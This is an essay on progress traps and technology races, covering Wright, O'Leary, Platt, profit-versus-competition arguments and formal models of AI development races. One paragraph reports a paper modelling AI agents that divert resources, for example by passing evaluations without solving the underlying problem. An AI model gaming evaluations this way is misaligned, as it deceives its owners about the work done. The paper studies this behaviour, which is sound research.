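# Progress traps and technology races: why societies keep building technologies they think dangerous

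## What a progress trap is, and four explanations of why societies enter one

A progress trap is an advance that brings early gains and later harms, and that a society cannot or will not reverse because it would lose too much in the short term. The loss may be food or money, or only the standing of the people in charge. Most examples are technical, such as better ways to hunt, water fields or fight. Environmental writers have used the idea most, but it applies equally to technologies that people keep building while saying publicly that the result may be disastrous. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. Ignorance cannot fully explain such cases, and the other explanations are of two kinds. In a structural explanation, the situation (rivals, rewards, dependence on what already exists) would lead most well-informed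 actors to the same risky choice. In a bias explanation, the choice comes from mistaken or self-serving judgement, in individuals or in an institution's routines.

A progress trap differs from an ordinary side effect in that people fail to turn back, and some writers blur this distinction. Ramapo College's *Behavioral Progress Traps* (2011) presents the concept as an elaboration of "unintended consequences". On his blog, *escaping the progress trap*, Daniel O'Leary, who has worked on the subject since 1990, treats "unintended consequences", "collapse" and "escalation of commitment" as other names for the same thing. But a company that finds a fault in its product and withdraws it has faced an unintended consequence without entering a trap. The harm also doesn't have to be a surprise, since the builders of the atomic bomb knew what it would do.

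### Where the term comes from

The phrase "progress trap" predates the book that made it known. In May 1975 the newspaper of Florence, Alabama, carried an Associated Press story headlined "Brazil Caught in Jaws of Progress Trap", about the Brazilian government having to choose between economic development and the health of its environment. James David Barber used the term in an article about torture in *The Bryan Times* in August 1985. In 1989 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a series by Walter Krämer on medicine as a *Fortschrittsfalle*, the German equivalent. O'Leary's 1990 study, done independently at Concordia University in Montreal, was titled *The Progress Trap – Science, Humanity and Environment*, and he published a book, *Escaping the Progress Trap*, in 2007.

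The term "progress trap" came into wide use through Ronald Wright, a novelist and historian trained in archaeology, who gave the 2004 Massey Lectures, an annual series on Canadian public radio. The book of the lectures, *A Short History of Progress*, stayed on Canadian best-seller lists for more than a year and led to a 2011 documentary film, *Surviving Progress*. Wright has said more than once that he coined the term, for instance in *Seven Questions for Ronald Wright*, an interview by the publisher House of Anansi. The 1975 headline predates his use, though he may well have come up with the term independently. He added an account of how a society gets from the gain to the harm.

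### Wright's mechanism

Wright (2019), in *Ronald Wright: Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, defined the trap as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". His usual example of why scale matters, repeated in Books from Scotland's *A Short History of Progress*, is the mammoth hunt. Palaeolithic hunters who learned to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, but those who learned to kill 200 by driving a whole herd over a cliff had made too much.

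Hunting is also Wright's earliest full case. *Humanity: Caught in a Progress Trap, Again* (Evans, 2013), a review of his book, describes what happened. Better weapons, fully developed by about 15,000 years ago, brought a period of plenty. More meat fed more children, who became hunters, and the herds shrank. Big animals disappeared from one continent after another, and spear points grew smaller as people turned from mammoths to rabbits. Wright concludes that "The perfection of hunting spelled the end of hunting as a way of life" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, *A Short History of Progress*). Most of the survivors became farmers.

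Farming brought rulers and made societies dependent on it. In Wright's example, a small village on good land beside a river is a sensible idea, but it grows into a city that paves over the land that fed it. A city is hard to move, and by then there are more people than the older way of life could feed. Wright compares this to climbing a ladder and kicking out the rungs below. World population was about one billion in 1825, on the eve of the steam age, and he thinks the sustainable figure would drop back to roughly that level if industrial civilisation collapsed. Górski and Wierzbicki read his passage about this back to him in an interview in *Put bluntly, billions would die*.

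The harm, meanwhile, appears slowly. The Sumerians, in what is now southern Iraq, irrigated a dry plain with river water, which left salt in the soil. The fields took centuries to turn white. Wright told Hoggan (2013), in *Locked in The Progress Trap*, that after about a thousand years crops yielded a quarter of what they once had, though in his book he gives a third.

When the harm appears, the people with the power to change course are those who would lose most by changing it. Copán, a Maya city in Honduras, grew from about 5,000 people to 28,000 in a century and a half, and farmers had to move onto hillsides where the soil washed away. According to Wright, its rulers responded by building higher pyramids and giving the kings more power. Other writers dispute some of his ancient history, particularly his account of Easter Island, but he describes a possible mechanism clearly: small-scale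 success leads to expansion and dependence, the harm appears later, and leaders would lose status by turning back.

The weapons example fits this sequence less well than Wright suggests. In the opening of the first lecture, reproduced in YouScribe's *Short History Of Progress* (2010), he follows explosives from the Chinese firecracker to the cannon, the high-explosive shell and finally the atomic bomb, at which point "we have made rather too much progress". But people learned of the bomb's danger quickly. In the 1940s, several of the scientists who made it told politicians that the new weapons had to be got rid of, and governments kept them. Exhausted soil and growing populations played no part, and the catastrophe has so far not come. Hunting and the bomb follow the same pattern, in which each improvement helps until one is too large, but it is not obvious that they share a cause. Hunters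 may not have known how few animals remained, whereas a government with warheads knows what they do and fears giving them up while another government keeps its own.

Wright offers several causes. In The Varsity's *Apocalypse soon* (2004), an interview from the week of the last lecture, he says that people are short-sighted, and that this matters more now that things move fast. In the book he leaves open whether the failure to look ahead is inborn, a legacy of millions of years of living hand to mouth, or just "inertia, greed, and foolishness" that a steep social hierarchy encourages. To Hoggan he blamed rich owners of oil and gas for paying for propaganda about the climate, and a public that was glad to believe it. In the interview with House of Anansi he blames a form of capitalism concerned only with short-term profit. Better forecasts should help if the cause is short-sightedness, but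 they would change little if the cause is that somebody profits, for as long as the profit lasts. Wright told Hoggan that he could smell the fire but was not a fireman. He was writing a warning, so he had little need to choose among these explanations.

### O'Leary's account

O'Leary does choose, and puts the cause in how people think and solve problems. Specialists learn to approach problems with the tools of their own field, and institutions with short-term interests reward them for quick results. The side effects appear outside the field, where the specialists aren't looking, and the usual response is another technical fix. Irrigation that slowly ruins the land is one of his cases, as it is for Wright, but he also includes the decline of Control Data Corporation, an American computer maker, which suggests he means the idea to apply broadly. On his blog he adds that innovations combine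 in ways nobody planned. For example, ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere splits chlorine atoms from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, and the chlorine then breaks down ozone. He also thinks societies get used to hardship and lose the motive to prevent it.

If faulty thinking causes progress traps, better thinking is the way out, and O'Leary writes that people who understand the traps can solve them. That is a reasonable hope for the engineer who never considered the salt, but much less so for two armed governments that each already understand the danger.

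The part of O'Leary's case that rests on neuroscience has weak support. Roger Sperry won a Nobel Prize for research on the different abilities of the brain's two hemispheres. O'Leary infers that modern societies rely too heavily on the analytical style of the left hemisphere and so lose sight of the wider ecological picture. Iain McGilchrist argued along similar lines in *The Master and His Emissary* (2009). But the research concerned what each half of a person's brain can do, and applying it to how a society makes decisions is an analogy. Daniel Klein, a sympathetic reader of McGilchrist, agreed in a comment under an Econlib article (2019) that critics had justly discredited older interpretations of the two hemispheres, but he distinguished McGilchrist's from those, though a blog comment is slight evidence either way. O'Leary's point about specialists does not depend on the neuroscience,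 since it can be made as a claim about training and institutional habit.

### The social trap

The progress trap closely resembles the social trap, a psychological concept that John Platt described in *American Psychologist* in 1973. Platt built on B. F. Skinner's finding that behaviour followed by a prompt reward tends to recur. If the reward comes at once and the harm comes later, or falls on somebody else, people will keep doing the thing even though it leaves them all worse off. The trap can catch one person, such as a smoker, or a group, such as fishing crews that empty a sea. Platt also named the opposite case, the "social fence", where a small immediate inconvenience keeps people from an action that would help everyone. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a mattress falls on to a road and drivers queue to get round it, but none of them stops to drag it away.

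Brechner, at Arizona State University, ran the first laboratory version. He had groups of students press buttons for points that counted towards course credit. The points came from a common pool, a lighted display showed how many remained, and the students knew that the game ended when the pool was empty. Everybody could have earned all the credit they needed at a moderate pace, but a few fast players could empty the pool for the whole group. Groups that could communicate kept the pool fuller, both in this game and in a later replication in an online world.

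Platt's concept is broader than the progress trap because it doesn't require an invention, and it is more exact about the mechanism. It separates harm that comes later from harm that falls on others, a distinction Wright doesn't make. A smoker who prefers tonight's cigarette to his health in thirty years is arguably misjudging his own interest, which is a form of bias. A fishing crew that overfishes may be judging its interest correctly, because another boat will catch the fish it leaves behind. Platt's remedies included changing the rewards, for instance by taxing pollution, which can work even on people who have made no mistake.

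### Four concepts from economics and game theory

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* uses artificial fertiliser as its main example. Fertiliser made it possible to grow far more food, and so to feed more people, but it also has side effects on human health and the wider living world. Farmers pay for the fertiliser but for few of those effects. In the second half of his interview with Hoggan, Wright asked for "full-cost accounting" in measures of economic progress, by which he meant that they should count the contribution of natural systems.

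Lock-in is dependence on a technology that becomes harder to abandon the longer people use it. Ramapo College gives the example of New York or Los Angeles having to go a month without electricity or petrol. A century earlier, both were luxuries, and a city could have used other means. People gave up those alternatives as they came to trust the supply.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Two companies face this dilemma if each gains customers by skipping a safety test, whether or not its rival runs the test. Neither will keep a promise to test unless somebody can enforce it.

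In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hunter who leaves to catch a hare does so because he doubts the others will stay. This kind of race can end without punishment once each side has good reason to believe the other will stop. It can look identical to a prisoner's dilemma from the outside.

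### The trouble with hindsight

The main weakness of the concept of a progress trap is that people usually identify traps in hindsight. Wright himself says the dangers are "seldom seen before it's too late". If the only evidence that Sumer fell into a progress trap is that it failed, then calling it a trap renames the failure without explaining it.

CFCs show why a progress trap is hard to recognize early. O'Leary uses them as an example of innovation with an effect that nobody anticipated. Wright, in his interview with House of Anansi, lists their phase-out among the farsighted laws that respect natural limits. Both are right. CFCs brought early gains and later harms, and societies did manage to give them up. But nothing about them in their first profitable decades distinguished them from a technology that would prove impossible to give up.

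In Wright's view, the absence of disaster so far does not settle whether a society has avoided a progress trap. He told an audience in 2013 that "success is defined by the final outcome", as The Tyee (2013) reported, and that humanity would not truly have succeeded in avoiding atomic war until it had destroyed the weapons. This is reasonable as a claim about risk, because a long period without disaster may be due to luck. But it also means that eighty years without a catastrophe would not count against the claim that nuclear weapons are a trap, although a catastrophe would confirm it. Wright also told Górski and Wierzbicki that AI and planetary engineering are "highly likely to be progress traps" because they are so powerful and carry such great risks. That is a reason to expect danger, but whether societies could turn back depends on what drives them to keep building these technologies.

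### Four explanations and what each predicts

A theory of why societies enter progress traps can be more useful than the concept alone if it predicts what would change when the supposed cause goes away. Four explanations recur in the literature. Under competition, an actor takes the risk because somebody else will get there first if it does not. Under profit, the actor gains by going ahead while others bear much of the harm, whether or not it has a rival. Under lock-in, the society already depends on the technology and would suffer immediately if it gave the technology up. These three explanations are structural. Under bias, the people who decide underrate the danger or overrate their ability to control it, often in the direction that suits them. The predictions in the table follow from these definitions, with each cause taken by itself.

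| Explanation | The rival disappears | The profit motive is absent | The danger becomes well known | One actor stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The actor slows down and spends more on safety | The race goes on if winning still brings power, security or prestige | Little changes in a prisoner's dilemma; in a stag hunt the race can end if each side trusts the other to stop | Others carry on, and the one who stopped loses its place |
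| Profit | A monopolist continues, perhaps with less hurry | Development slows or never starts | Little changes until law, liability or customers make the developer pay for the harm | Other firms take over the market, and investors move their money |
| Lock-in | Nothing changes, because users still depend on the technology | Nothing much changes; a public utility is as dependent as a private one | People continue knowingly and leave slowly, as substitutes appear | The one who stops suffers at once, even if it has no rivals |
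| Bias | The actor continues, since it thinks the risk is small or the benefit large | Enthusiasts continue, though with less reason to deceive themselves | Behaviour changes, provided that the warning gets through | The one who stops loses less than it feared, or even gains |

One actor stopping alone is a weak test of whether competition or profit is at work, because somebody else steps in either way. The disappearance of a rival is a much better test, but clean cases are rare because a firm that loses one competitor usually has another or expects one.

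Publicizing the danger should help distinguish bias from the structural explanations, but if people carry on after the warning, a defender of the bias explanation can always reply that they haven't really taken it in. No conduct could then count against the theory. Testing it therefore requires separate evidence of what the decision-makers believed, such as private memoranda or what they did with their own money. For example, a manager who plays down a hazard in public but privately insures himself against it is not biased about the hazard.

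The causes can also produce one another. A company under pressure from a rival has a motive to believe its product is safe, and after some years its staff may sincerely believe it. Removing the rival would then slow the company down and eventually improve its judgement too. An observer who saw only the slowdown would attribute all of it to competition.

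## The argument that profit drives risky development, and the replies

The belief that businesses do dangerous things for money is much older than the term "progress trap". Stated as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Investors reward growth, so a company that expands quickly can raise more money than a cautious one.
2. Much of the harm from a new technology falls on people outside the company.
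3. A company that holds back to avoid the harm loses capital and customers to companies that don't.
4. The winners gain influence over the rules, and use it to avoid paying for the harm.

If all four premises are true, companies will keep developing technologies that do more harm than good, even when their managers know about the harm. Critics of profit-driven technology differ mainly in which premise they rely on, and many do not distinguish the desire for profit from the pressure of competition.

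### Marx and the treadmill of production

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that capital takes no account of a worker's health or length of life unless society compels it to. He blamed competition rather than wicked employers. He saw competition as an outside force that acts on each capitalist, whatever he would prefer. A rival who finds a cheaper method can undersell everyone else until they adopt it too, so an owner has to keep expanding his business just to preserve it.

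Marx's best evidence is a petition he cites in a footnote. In 1863, 26 firms in the Staffordshire potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law on child labour. They deplored the conditions in their own industry but said that no agreement among manufacturers could end them. Owners content to profit from children's work would have had little reason to ask for the law. The petition isn't conclusive, because large firms may have expected a new rule to hurt their smaller competitors more, but it is what one would expect from people in a prisoner's dilemma who want someone to enforce an agreement. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries the following year.

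In *The Environment* (1980), the American sociologist Allan Schnaiberg argued that workers and governments also come to depend on growth, in a cycle he called the "treadmill of production". Firms invest their profits in machinery that replaces workers and uses more energy and materials. The displaced workers need new jobs, which only further growth can provide, and governments need the growth for tax revenue. Unions and politicians therefore support the next round of investment, although it brings more pollution and displaces more workers. This is partly a lock-in explanation, since everyone who depends on growth would suffer at once if it stopped.

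*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, restates Schnaiberg's idea as game theory. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes suggested that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. Output per hour has risen about eightfold since then, yet people still work roughly twice the hours he suggested. Dasdan argues that each firm does better by expanding output than by shortening hours, whatever other firms do. He derives this result from five conditions, which together describe a prisoner's dilemma among several actors whose choices harm others and who can't easily enforce a deal.

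None of the five conditions refers to profit. The payoff could also be territory or survival, and one of Dasdan's cases is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. He applies the same conditions to AI development. His proof shows that a bad outcome follows if the conditions hold, but it can't settle the factual question of whether an AI company really does better by racing whatever its rivals do. The history of working hours also suggests that competitive pressure has limits. According to figures Dasdan cites, annual hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000. They fell even though firms competed throughout, but the decline has largely stalled since the 1970s.

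### Profit without rivals, and rivals without profit

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the most general version of the argument in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch is an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, and Alexander uses the name for what drives a system that everyone in it dislikes but nobody can leave. He gives fourteen examples of what he calls multipolar traps, which a reader's summary, Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, defines as situations in which what is best for an individual makes the group worse off.

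Capitalism is only one of Alexander's fourteen cases. In another, rats on a crowded island give up art because the rats that spend all their time looking for food outbreed the artists. The others include arms races, cancer, and scientists who keep using weak statistical methods because better ones would yield fewer exciting results. In the fiercest contests, somebody gains an advantage by sacrificing a value that doesn't help them win. Their competitors do the same or disappear, and eventually the survivors are about as competitive as before, but the value is gone.

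The most useful example for separating profit from competition comes from Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post in defence of markets. It describes a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each with its own owner. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together the farms wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. Then one owner disconnects his filter and earns $999, while the rest earn $699. The others notice and do the same, and profits return to zero.

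The result depends on who owns the farms and who suffers from the waste. In the right-hand column of this table, the same $1 million of monthly damage falls on a village downstream instead of the farms.

| | The waste harms the farms | The waste harms the village |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate owners | Nobody filters, and each owner earns nothing | Nobody filters, and each owner earns $1,000 |
| One owner of all the farms | The owner filters and earns $700,000 | The owner does not filter and earns $1,000,000 |

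A single owner protects the lake if the damage would cost him money, but he allows the damage if only the village would suffer, even though he has no rivals. So a monopoly can solve the problem Alexander describes without preventing harm to outsiders.

The example so far leaves out competition in the ordinary sense, because no farm takes customers from another. Suppose one of the thousand owners cares about the village and is willing to spend $300 a month on a filter. He can afford it if he earns $1,000 a month. If price-cutting reduces each farm's earnings to $200, the filter leaves him losing $100 a month, and he has to remove it or close. Competition therefore explains why an owner pollutes even when he would rather not, whereas the profit motive is enough to explain why an indifferent owner does.

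A charge of more than $300 a month on every farm without a filter would work in all these cases. It would give the indifferent owner a reason to install one, and it would raise costs for everyone, so the owner who cares about the village would no longer be at a disadvantage.

Nintil uses the distinction to challenge Alexander's example of a sweatshop owner who would like to pay his workers more but can't. The owner may not care much about his workers, in which case the bad conditions reflect his preferences and no agreement among owners would improve them. This seems true of some employers, but not of others such as the Staffordshire potters. Nintil also objects that perfect competition, in which no firm can pursue any value except profit, doesn't exist, and that real firms have some slack. This is a good reply to the claim that competition eventually destroys every other value, but it doesn't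 establish how much slack a particular industry has. It also implies that high profits can make caution easier, because a company with a comfortable margin can pay for safety if it wants to.

Rival companies can also agree to stop competing. PayPal and X.com merged in 2000 because their founders feared that a financial crash would ruin both, and makers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to shrink their declining industry in an orderly way. These companies did so because it helped their own businesses, but a merger between two polluters would not by itself help the village they pollute.

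Nintil argues more generally that most dealings between people repeat, and that cooperation is often stable when they do. According to Dasdan, the theory behind this requires that the players be patient, that the game go on indefinitely, and that each player be able to see what the others do. A race with a decisive finish breaks the second condition. If companies believe that the first to build a technology will gain a permanent lead, they expect no next round in which the losers could punish the winner.

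People also race without expecting a profit. James Watson and Francis Crick competed with Linus Pauling for the credit of discovering the structure of DNA. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* lists curiosity, profit, rivalry and national security as motives for invention. If so, removing the profit might do little to slow a technology that armies and scientists also want.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

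Defenders of markets can accept that a company will ignore harm to outsiders, but reply that the law can make the company pay for that harm by letting victims sue. Insurers that expect to pay the claims will charge more to cover dangerous practices, and customers avoid brands they no longer trust. Nintil gives workplace safety as an example. In richer countries, people expect a safe workplace unless the contract says otherwise, and the courts work well enough to enforce that expectation.

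This reply addresses the premise that harm falls on others, and for many products it is a good one. But it depends on somebody being able to trace the harm to its source while the company still exists. The Consilience Project gives thalidomide, a drug that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, as a case where the cause was relatively easy to establish. The drug caused severe deformities in babies. In a harder case, a person may be exposed to hundreds of carcinogens, each below its legal limit, and won't know whom to sue because no test can show what they do in combination. The Consilience Project also says that manufacturers often knew of the harm long before the public did, and that some hid or destroyed the evidence. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore encourage a company to destroy evidence as well as to make its products safer.

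Liability is also weakest for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company behind it is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so its owners have no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Compulsory insurance narrows the gap up to the limit of the policy, but no insurer could cover the largest disasters, which are the main concern in a debate about progress traps.

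*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes that the human capacity to check AI systems' work does not expand easily to meet demand. It argues that companies under pressure to scale up will find it "privately rational" to deploy unverified systems, while others bear part of the cost. It also predicts large profits for businesses that verify AI output or take on liability for it. If that is right, the pursuit of profit will drive some of the remedy as well as the problem. But companies will buy verification only if they expect to suffer for skipping it, so the prediction depends partly on the law.

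*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert resources from the work their owners intended, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was supposed to measure. This diversion costs the owner money, so a company has a selfish reason to prevent it. The paper examines whether that cost disciplines AI agents enough or whether competitive markets could still allow large losses. In either case, the incentive covers only the owner's losses, so it would not lead a company to stop an agent that does profitable work for it but damages somebody else's computers.

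### Who chooses the direction of technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasise the role of power. They reject the idea that technology develops along a fixed path. The same scientific knowledge can lead to machines that replace workers or to tools that make workers more productive, and people with money and the ability to persuade others choose between these. In their account, new technology made most people richer only when unions, voters or other groups were strong enough to claim a share. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo similarly argue, in Dasdan's summary, that market distortions lead firms to invest more in displacing workers than is good for society.

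Greed is only part of Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation, though. One of their main cases is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal and then persuaded investors to fund a sea-level canal across Panama. Roughly 20,000 people died, mostly of disease, and the company went bankrupt in 1889. De Lesseps had succeeded once despite experts' doubts and believed he would again. His investors wanted a profit, but they lost their money because they trusted his judgement, so the case supports the bias explanation at least as well as the profit explanation.

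Another defence of markets is that they stop unprofitable projects, whereas a government can go on funding a failure out of taxes. This is a real advantage, but bankruptcy stopped the French canal in Panama only after most of the harm was done. Investors may abandon a careful project as easily as a dangerous one if it is unprofitable, and they may fund years of losses if they expect the winner to dominate a market. The defence therefore answers critics who think capitalism can't stop anything, but it doesn't address dangerous projects that make money.

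The Consilience Project places more of the blame on belief in the "progress narrative", the widespread idea that innovation, markets and scientific institutions generally improve human life. People who hold this belief measure progress by a few numbers, mostly economic and military, and don't look for harm that those numbers don't measure. Social media is its example of how belief and profit combine. The first platform to attract users collects more data, which improves the product and attracts more investment. The platforms therefore had a strong incentive to talk up the benefits and press on despite early warnings about addiction. When the harm appeared, the companies could say that nobody could have predicted it.

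The account explains well how a belief can survive because it is useful to the people who spread it, but it explains less well why everybody else shares the belief. The Consilience Project suggests that people who gain little from progress but still believe in it suffer from something like Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages come to sympathise with their captors. This reasoning treats belief in progress as evidence against progress, whether or not the believer has gained from it. A simpler possibility is that many believers have compared their lives with their grandparents' and prefer their own.

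The most popular reply rests on that possibility and holds that innovation has brought large net gains. The Consilience Project concedes much of this. Nobody wants surgery without anaesthetic or the return of smallpox. The project also lists dozens of harms from artificial fertiliser and industrial farming, but doesn't try to weigh them against the lives the extra food supports. The reply is strong against the view that technology has done more harm than good overall, and it shows that slowing innovation means losing some benefits.

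But a good average record is weak evidence that the next project is safe, particularly if that project could do far more harm than any past one did. It also doesn't show that the gains required the harm, since a farm can use fertiliser and still pay to clean up the river.

### The critique applied to AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case against developing AI for profit in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy that pursues endless growth is itself misaligned with human wellbeing, and that the AI systems it produces are unlikely to be better aligned. They write that the incentives behind AI development, "competition, profit, speed", conflict with safety. Their proposals come from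 post-growth economics, a group of theories that reject growth in national income as a goal for rich countries.

O'Neill and colleagues say that developing human-level AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. This doesn't follow, because a company can pursue growth without training its AI to do the same. It trains the AI to do tasks that customers will pay for, and whether dangerous goals would emerge from that is a separate, technical question. The claim that commercial pressure leaves less time and money for safety is more plausible and doesn't depend on what goals the AI learns, though O'Neill and colleagues support it mainly by argument.

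Their remedies show why it matters to distinguish profit from competition. For the arms race between the big technology companies, they propose democratic ownership and not-for-profit business models. They cite research suggesting that such organisations respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems than shareholder-owned companies do. These changes would weaken the profit motive, but two non-profit laboratories would still have a reason to hurry if both wanted to be first or needed money for computers. Their proposals for taxes and for caps on energy or computing power seem better suited to a race, because they would bind all competitors in a country equally, whoever owns them.

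O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong argument for nationalising AI development. An old reply to critics of capitalism applies here, which is that planned economies built dangerous technologies too. The Soviet Union made nuclear weapons without any shareholders. This refutes the claim that only profit leads to risky development, but not the weaker claim that profit is one sufficient cause among several. O'Neill and colleagues could add that Soviet planners pursued growth as eagerly as any company. A factory manager with a production target, like a company with a sales target, is rewarded for output even when the waste harms people downstream.

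Soviet planners had a rival abroad, so their conduct also fits the competition explanation. Alexander considered whether an absolute ruler might escape competitive pressure, since he has nobody left to compete with. Readers objected that a dictator is always competing, because he has to keep his generals and officials from replacing him.

If the United States nationalised its AI companies, it would remove their shareholders and end the race among them, but the government would still face competition from China. O'Neill and colleagues suggest instead a shared international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This could also end the race between countries if the leading ones joined and did not keep separate programmes at home.

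## Models in which well-informed firms race

Critics such as O'Neill and colleagues say that competition leaves less time and money for safety, but an argument in words can't show how much danger a sensible firm would accept before it stopped. Economists and philosophers have tried to work this out with formal models. They specify what each firm wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. The firms in these models generally know how dangerous the technology is, so if they race, it isn't because they misjudge the danger.

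### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

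The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar set-up, gives two reasons why a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Being first may not bring a very large advantage, and a disaster could damage the wider economy that the company cares about.

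Suppose the two best teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with safety just below 0.3, and would do so because a 30% chance of winning safely is better than losing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.2, since its rival would then have to give up all safety to win. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%, and both teams know it. With enmity of 0.5, the leader would be secure with safety of 0.4. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader is secure equals the gap in skill divided by the enmity.

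More teams raise the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill varies randomly between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The average chance of disaster at full enmity therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk, a result described as surprising in the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*. Under the same assumptions, two teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, would each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%. Without this knowledge, a team that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning only slightly, whereas a leader that knows its rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

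The danger in this model is greater when taking risks improves a team's chances more than skill does. Each team makes only one choice, so it cannot slow down to win a rival's trust or speed up to punish a rival that cheats.

### More firms, and a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm wants to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of being first, while those put into safety lower the chance of doom but delay AGI's arrival.

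In this model, dividing the industry among more firms makes AGI more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm spends a larger share of its budget on speed instead of safety. One reason to expect this is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, and each of ten equal firms has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, but firms still race. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

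A hypothetical example shows how racing can be rational. Suppose safe AGI would be worth $10 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, a disaster would cost each firm $20 billion, and finishing the system costs the winner $1 billion. The chance of disaster is 40% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 60% of $10 billion, minus 40% of $20 billion, minus $1 billion, or a loss of $3 billion. The loser's expected loss is 40% of $20 billion, or $8 billion. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that is sure somebody will build it would rather be the winner.

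In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they increase the risk of doom only when the industry is above the critical size, and reduce it below that size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources may improve safety in a market with fewer firms because they let firms pursue both speed and safety. A government that restricted computer chips might therefore make a small industry less safe, but could make a crowded one safer.

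Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if a company could convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals would slow down too, possibly leaving all of them better off. They add that companies may ask for regulation because a common rule would relieve the pressure on everyone, as the Staffordshire potters seem to have done in 1863.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anybody

Common sense suggests that there must be some level of danger at which even fierce rivals would stop. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that there need not be one. He compares the expected payoffs of a leader, who deploys AGI, and a follower, who doesn't:

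- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is the damage to each side if it isn't. I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the prize. Tan expects S to be close to zero.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to lead or follow. If S is less than one half, leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π). But the leader expects a profit only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys AGI despite expecting a loss.

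The invented example falls inside this region. Leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than about $1.7 billion, but profitable only above $15 billion. If a disaster cost each firm $200 billion instead of $20 billion, the leader would expect to lose $75 billion and the follower $80 billion. Leading would be better by the same $5 billion.

This result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival is already accelerating, so a player that waits can expect somebody else to build AGI. If neither firm in the example deployed, each would lose nothing instead of $3 billion. A firm in the suicide region would therefore hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, which makes this a stag hunt under Tan's payoffs. A worse disaster gives both sides more reason to want an agreement.

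Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. That may describe AI fairly, but it means distrust keeps the players racing, and distrust can change. Tan partly accepts this. He thinks the leader could turn to safety if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy AGI for a long time. He expects monitoring to work less well near the end, when a player that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system first.

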